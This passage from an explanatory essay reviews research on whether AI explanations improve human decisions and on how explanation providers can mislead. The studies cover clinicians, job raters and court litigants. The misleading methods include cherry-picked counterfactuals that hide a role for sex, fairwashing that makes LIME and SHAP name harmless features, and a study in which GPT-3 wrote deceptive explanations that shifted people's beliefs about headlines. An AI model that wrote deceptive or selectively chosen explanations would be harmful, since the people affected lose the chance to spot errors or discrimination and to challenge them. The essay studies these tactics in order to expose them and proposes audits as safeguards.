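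By itself, the 4.4-point gain is also weak evidence about the effect of explanations, because it compares clinicians who had both a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who had neither.

### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment has to compare AI advice that includes one with the same advice alone. Haag (2026) made this comparison in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of many earlier experiments. People did better with explained AI advice than with no advice, but only slightly better than with the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain from explanations may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

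Results for specialists are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad saliency map. The improvement from adding the map was not statistically significant. The experiment was one of only eight studies in the review, about one in six, that the reviewers rated as having a low risk of bias.

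Language models can now write fluent explanations, which people tend to like. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which ordinary users found a written explanation more convincing than a SHAP chart alone 93% of the time. Marusich and colleagues also ran their own experiment to test whether written explanations lead to better decisions.

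In one study, 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether the answer had been right.

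Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People with neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction, and much of the extra agreement seems to have come from cases where the model was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations swayed people less than the neutral ones, perhaps because people could tell that the explanations were meant to persuade them. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with newer models and found them similar enough that they don't expect very different results. They have not tested the newer explanations on people.

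*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured understanding, trust and reliance together. The 218 participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk and rated how well each applicant suited the job. An algorithm's rating was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, had affected each of the algorithm's ratings.

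The charts for the three bad ratings contained obvious mistakes. One counted an applicant's final grade strongly against them, although the CV showed that it was above average. The researchers expected people to compare the two and lose faith in the rating. Here is what happened instead:

- **Felt understanding went up.** People with charts rated their understanding at 3.04 out of 5, against 2.58 for people without.
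- **Trust barely changed.** The two groups gave the algorithm about the same trust ratings.
- **Reliance got worse.** People with charts stayed closer to the bad ratings than people without them. For the accurate ratings, the charts made no significant difference.

The effect on reliance was small, and the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis after their main hypothesis about explanations had failed, so it needs replication. Still, it fits the earlier results and shows why asking people about trust or understanding is not enough, since their answers would not have revealed that the charts were doing harm.

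Few of these experiments resemble real work. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), a review of recent studies, argues that the field largely overlooks realistic decision-making. A crowd worker who misjudges a beer review loses a few cents, while a loan officer may have to answer for a bad loan. That could make the officer more careful, but he may also be under pressure to meet a target. The best current estimate is that explanations add little to the average quality of decisions and often make people more willing to agree with the AI. The size of either effect in a working bank or hospital is much less certain.

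### Empty explanations

If an explanation can persuade people without helping them judge, it may not need to give them any information. Suppose our applicant's bank writes: "Our model carried out a detailed assessment of your financial circumstances and found that you do not currently meet our lending criteria." The letter is polite and true, but it only repeats that the bank refused her. American credit law rejects reasons this vague, but many automated decisions fall outside it.

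Such a letter could still reassure her, just as "because I have to make copies" satisfied people in the photocopier queue. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest two ways this might work. An organisation that offers an explanation seems open, and people may take openness as a sign that its system is trustworthy. Or the explanation may make people feel they understand, so they stop checking. Hunsicker and colleagues also cite research showing that people can trust an inaccurate system even when the explanation is nonsensical.

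The researchers think something like this may have happened in their experiment, but the experiment can't show whether it did. Each misleading chart contained information that supported the low rating it came with, so people may simply have believed what the chart showed.

To tell whether people respond to an explanation's content or just its presence, researchers need explanations that look real but have lost their content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to make them. The researchers took explanations of recommended insulin doses, shuffled which contribution belonged to which feature, and had experts remove any combination that might make medical sense by accident. Clinicians then chose doses after seeing these explanations, without knowing that anything was wrong. If scrambled explanations influence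 people as much as real ones do, the influence doesn't come from the content.

A bank could run a similar test on its letters by putting refused applicants' explanations in the wrong files and asking its loan officers to find the mismatches. If the officers can't, the letters contain nothing specific to any applicant.

This would catch vague letters but not every empty explanation. As Günther and colleagues showed, a SHAP chart can leave an applicant unable to predict the model's other decisions, even though it shows her own figures and a loan officer could check it against her file. Because the chart is full of numbers, she is also less likely to suspect this than if she had received a vague letter.

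### The court-ruling study

People on the receiving end of a decision have a further choice, which is whether to fight it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked (a process explanation), another learned how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, gives these average ratings on seven-point scales:

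| | No explanation | With an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

The researchers found that explanations raised trust mainly by making the procedure seem fair. Respect was the largest factor, accounting for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, said that a court that explains a decision shows respect for people's wish to understand it.

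On one reading, the court has earned its legitimacy. A losing litigant who suspects that a machine decided everything has good reason to be less angry if she learns that it didn't. She may also avoid paying for a hopeless appeal. Respect also has value in its own right. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two values in letting people contest a ruling, correcting errors and respecting their dignity. An explanation that treats a litigant as someone who deserves reasons could respect her dignity even if it did nothing to correct errors.

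But the error-correcting value matters as well, and a fall in appeals could mean that fewer people are challenging rulings that are wrong. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and the court has made a mistake in 100 of them. These figures are invented:

| | Wrong rulings appealed (of 100) | Correct rulings appealed (of 900) | All appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanations | 60 | 540 | 600 |
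| Explanations that help people judge their case | 80 | 360 | 440 |
| Explanations that only calm people down | 44 | 396 | 440 |

Both kinds of explanation reduce the total number of appeals by the same amount, but 20 more victims of a mistake appeal than before with the first kind, and 16 fewer with the second. A court that only counted appeals or surveyed litigants' trust could not tell which kind it was using.

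The press release doesn't mention any comparison between right and wrong rulings, so the published figures don't establish which of these readings is correct either, though the effects of the two kinds of explanation offer a hint. A general account of how an AI works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for an account of how the AI reached its recommendation. The general account would be the same for every litigant, so it can't reveal a mistake in anyone's own case. A litigant could reasonably take comfort from learning that the system is reliable in general, but most of the effect doesn't seem to have depended on information about her case.

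The importance of respect supports the same conclusion. It is good for a court to show respect, but a well-written, empty explanation could probably convey it too.

Even with explanations, participants were still more inclined to appeal than not, scoring above the midpoint of the scale on average. The results also call for some caution because participants only imagined the ruling. Someone who has really lost custody of a child or a large sum of money may be harder to console. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of the effects on people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system.

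A court that wanted to inform people as well as calm them could also give them the justification for its system. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people need this to judge their own result and the system as a whole, and to choose the right way to challenge it. The court could then repeat the Dublin experiment with mistakes in some of the rulings, and see whether the people who received those rulings became more likely to appeal.

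### When explanations help

Explanations are most useful when they make an answer easy to check. A loan officer who reads "card balance: −0.11" would have to investigate the model to check that number. If he reads "the model used a card balance of 4,800 euros, recorded on 3 March", he can compare it with the applicant's latest statement in a minute. Similarly, the radiologists in Senoner's study could check the highlighted parts of an X-ray themselves.

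It also helps if the reader could have answered correctly without the AI. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the book reviews were the exception to the general pattern. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw its answer explained were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that most people judged correctly on their own. Bansal and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing several obvious mistakes, even though explanations tend to persuade. Other differences between the tasks might explain the result instead.

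*AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises research in which people were more likely to question an AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted, while two wrong explanations that agreed could doubly mislead them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also reports that explanations that let people see how the model's reasoning differed from their own improved their judgement of when to hand over a task.

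Even when an explanation is easy to check, people may not check it. Hunsicker and colleagues' charts were on the same page as the CVs, so anyone could have compared them, but the charts still drew people towards the bad ratings. In the experiments with flats, it helped when people made their own estimates first. A bank could likewise ask loan officers to record a provisional decision before they see the model's score. That takes longer, and an officer might cling to a bad first impression, but he would at least have his own judgement to compare with the model's.

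## How can explanations be used to mislead on purpose?

An explanation that makes people more willing to accept a decision, right or wrong, is useful to anyone who has to defend that decision. A bank that refuses a loan usually writes the explanation, so it controls what the applicant learns about why she was refused.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this makes post hoc explanations unsuitable for what lawmakers expect of them. They distinguish cooperative contexts, where the people giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. Developers debugging their own model are in a cooperative context. If LIME and SHAP give them different answers, they can look at both, and they gain nothing by fooling themselves. But an applicant who suspects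 discrimination may use the explanation against the bank, which gives the bank a reason to send her one she can't use.

People with conflicting interests sometimes rely on each other's explanations. A garage could invent faults in a customer's car, but the customer can check with another garage and never come back. Bordt and colleagues think explanations build trust when people can test them and when the explainer has a reputation to lose over time, but our applicant gets only one letter and can't test it.

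She also has no correct answer to compare it with. Bordt and colleagues point out that there is no mathematically unique way to divide a complicated model's score among its features. Researchers can rule out absurd methods, but several reasonable ones remain, and they often disagree. The bank makes at least four choices that affect the result:

| The bank chooses | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| The explanation method | Four methods gave markedly different explanations of the same prediction by the same model. |
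| Its settings | LIME's weights depend on the kernel width, and counterfactuals depend on the distance measure. |
| The model | Two models for diabetes data agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. |
| The reference data | In a small example with two groups, using one group instead of everybody moved almost all of the attribution to another feature. |

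The bank can defend each of these choices as normal practice, so it can get an explanation it likes without tampering with anything. Bordt and colleagues conclude that local post hoc explanations are "either trivial or harmful" in adversarial contexts. That is too strong for counterfactuals, since anyone who can run the model can check whether one is true, but the bank can still choose which of many true statements to send her.

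### Choosing among true explanations

A single decision can have many counterfactual explanations. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou found that they could bring any feature into the explanation for one refused applicant from an Australian dataset by switching between search algorithms.

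*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. He tells her that she would have got it if she had earned 10,000 euros more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan. But Bob had also found another counterfactual explanation, that she would have got the loan at once if she had been a man. He had stated that he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so he should have given her this one.

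Everything Bob told Alice was true, and his advice worked, so she had no reason to look further. She still lost two years and the chance to challenge him for discrimination.

Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as cherry-picked if the provider's own ranking rule would have put a different one first. A provider can hide this by choosing the rule after seeing the candidates. In one of their examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of 25,000 euros. The lender would have approved either of these alternatives:

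| Alternative | Features changed | Distance from her data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A man with an income of 28,000 | 2 | 1.044 |
| A woman of 31 with a permanent job and an income of 26,000 | 3 | 1.025 |

The lender can hide the role of sex by putting the features on a common scale and choosing the alternative at the smallest distance, instead of the one with the fewest changes, which would reveal it. Both rules are standard, so an outsider who learned only that the lender uses distance would see nothing wrong.

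Goethals and colleagues discuss motives other than hiding discrimination. A recruiter might tell a rejected applicant that knowing Python would have got them an interview, and show an advertisement for a Python course beside the explanation. A car maker might pick an explanation of a crash that blames human error. A lender could discourage applicants it doesn't want by telling them to earn far more, while telling favoured applicants to ask for a slightly smaller loan, even if a smaller loan would have been enough for both groups. The model might treat both groups alike, in which case an auditor who tested only its decisions would find nothing wrong.

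### When simplification becomes manipulation

All short explanations leave things out, so an omission alone doesn't make one manipulative. Goethals and colleagues distinguish manipulation from a mistake by what the provider knows. A bank manipulates an applicant if it knows that another explanation would serve her better and withholds it for its own benefit, but not if it misjudges what she wants to hear about.

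The definition from Hinns and colleagues is easier to apply, because an auditor can check an explanation against a rule more easily than against a motive. But it doesn't always identify manipulation correctly. Suppose a bank ranks explanations by the number of changes, and the top one is that the applicant would have needed to be ten years older. A loan officer who instead tells her about her card and her car loan has cherry-picked by this definition, but has probably helped her. Another bank might adopt a rule that explanations never mention sex, follow it every time, and hide as much as Bob did. Hinns and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the rule is sound, so someone else has to judge whether it is.

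A bank often has a good reason to leave sex out of its advice to a rejected applicant, since she can't act on it. But the omission misleads her if she takes the advice as a full explanation of the refusal. The bank could prevent this by adding: "We looked only at things you could change. This letter does not show whether your sex or age affected the result."

That suggests testing an explanation by asking whether its provider would be willing to tell the reader what it left out and why. A bank that dropped 300 minor features to keep a letter short can admit this without embarrassment, but Bob can't say why he left out gender without revealing what he was hiding.

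Intent matters when deciding whether to blame the bank, but it makes less difference to the applicant. Some search software lets the user list the features that may appear in an explanation, and an employee might remove sex from the list without thinking about discrimination. The applicant then loses the same opportunity to object as if the bank had hidden it deliberately. A law against only deliberate deception would therefore miss many harmful omissions, and a bank that did act deliberately could claim the omission was an accident.

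### Wording that discourages objection

A bank can choose a fair explanation and still write the letter so that few people object. Here are two ways to end our applicant's letter:

- "Our system assessed more than 300 facts using a statistically validated method. The result is in line with our lending policy."
- "You scored 0.61, and we normally lend at 0.70. A loan officer can still approve your application. To ask for a review, call us by 14 April."

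Both could be true, but the first makes the matter seem closed to her. This could well work, as people in the Dublin study of court rulings were less inclined to appeal after reading even a general account of how the AI worked.

An explanation can also keep people trusting an AI's answer when it is wrong. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Of the 40 answers each person saw, 30 were wrong. In about 65% of cases, people said they based their trust on the explanation. Their average trust in these cases was 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

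Prior knowledge helped people tell wrong answers from right ones. When they relied on it, they rated their trust at 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. They were also much more suspicious of wrong answers to easy questions than to hard ones, and most applicants would find it hard to tell whether a credit model has judged them correctly. The explanations that best maintained trust sounded like sober expert advice, so an applicant can't expect a manipulative letter to sound pushy. However, the participants only rated their trust and had nothing to lose if they were wrong.

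### False accounts

Providers can also give false explanations. Goethals and colleagues discuss *fairwashing*, which means promoting the false impression that a model is fair. A bank could do this by writing that a decision was based on income when it was based on ethnicity. A provider who controls the model can even make standard methods such as LIME and SHAP name harmless features while the model discriminates, so the use of a well-known method is no evidence that an explanation is true. Popoola and Sheppard consider fairwashing a structural risk of all post hoc explanations, though this doesn't tell us how often companies do it.

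Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how much a misleading explanation can change people's trust in a model. They built a model that used race and gender to predict which US defendants would flee or commit a new crime if released on bail. They asked 41 law students with some knowledge of bail decisions whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, all of which matched more than 97% of the model's predictions.

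| What the student saw | Would trust the model |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own rules, including race and gender | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four | 70% |
| An explanation with past jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to put down to chance. The students' comments confirmed that they were mainly looking for race and gender. They trusted the model even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations. The explanations closely matched the model's predictions, but this did not protect the students from being misled, because the explanations could rely on proxies for race.

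The students looked for the right information, but the page they were given didn't contain it. Six other students used a tool that let them explore different explanations, with questions such as how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. This is encouraging, but six people is a very small sample. The tool also gave accurate answers, and a provider who wanted to mislead people would control the tool too.

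Language models make false accounts cheap to write. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested their effect in an online experiment with 589 people. The explanations gave reasons for believing or disbelieving a news headline, so they concerned the world and not the workings of a model. People rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then change their rating. Some saw only the label "true" or "false". Others also saw reasons written by GPT-3. These were the effects when the AI was wrong:

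| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |
| Both together | +1.03 | −2.44 |

The label accounted for about 70% of the damage, and the explanation accounted for the rest. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers had not committed to this comparison beforehand. Readers found explanations less credible when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons, but people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected.

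GPT-3 is a very old model, and a current one could probably write more convincing explanations. But Danry and colleagues generated several explanations for each headline and selected among them, so their results don't show the effect of a typical one. A reader who doubts a headline can look for other reports, while an applicant who doubts the bank's account of its own model has no other source.

### What could expose misuse

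A bank has less freedom to choose among explanations if it must fix its procedure before it sees the results. Hinns and colleagues want providers to publish the whole procedure, including the ranking rule, the random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) and how many steps the search may take. They recommend that whole sectors, such as banking, agree on a standard. Goethals and colleagues want governments to set standards in which the people affected have a say. Until such standards exist, they would require providers to disclose their method and settings, though they admit this would remove only some of the providers' flexibility.

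A bank that discloses its explanation procedure could still have tried fifty in private and published the one it liked best. An outside standard would prevent this, but the bank would still choose the model and so could still influence the explanations. When Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical person in the German credit data, fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for another.

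**Access to the model and data.** Hinns and colleagues examined what an auditor could detect if a provider secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. They used US census data and gave the auditor the code, the model, the seeds and the provider's stated ranking rule. When the stated rule was distance, the auditor could see that some explanations were not the best available. When the stated rule was the number of changes, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases but found problems in eight of the first hundred.

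At that rate, an auditor who checked ten random cases would miss the manipulation about 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰), and one who checked fifty would miss it less than 2% of the time. A larger sample is therefore worth the extra work.

Less access makes detection much harder. If the auditor doesn't know the seeds, ordinary random variation can hide deliberate selection. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the explanations that avoided the sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones, so they looked better by that measure. If applicants pool their letters but know nothing about the model or method, Hinns and colleagues think detection is infeasible in almost all realistic cases. Even with full access, an auditor can confirm that the published procedure produces a given explanation, but not that the bank never tried others and discarded them.

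**Independent testing of outcomes.** If an examiner can query the model, Bordt and colleagues advise ignoring the explanations and testing its decisions. Rerunning applications with only the sex changed would expose Bob's model, whatever he wrote in his letters. This is the best safeguard against fairwashing because the examiner chooses the test. But the examiner needs to be sure that the bank uses the model being tested, and Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how much query access can establish.

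They go too far when they call explanations useless once an examiner has this access, because an explanation can still suggest what to test. The explanations themselves also need checking. A lender with a fair model could still be sending discouraging letters to one group, and someone would have to compare the letters to find out.

EU law already requires companies to describe the procedure they "actually applied" in an automated decision. To counter selective explanations, lawmakers could also require a bank, for example, to list the features it excluded from its search for explanations, report whether changing a protected feature alone would have reversed the decision, and keep every explanation it generated for an applicant, including those it didn't send. A court could then order the bank to hand over a counterfactual showing that the decision would have been different if the applicant's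 gender had been different, which the applicant could never have found from the bank's letter. The bank might delete the record first, so such a duty would need penalties and protection for employees who report a missing record.

Bordt and colleagues think that if a society won't leave the provider any discretion, its only solution is to forbid black boxes for such decisions and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models. They expected these models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial contexts. A bank with an interpretable model could still write a selective letter, but if it had to publish the model, the applicant's adviser could look up what the letter left out.
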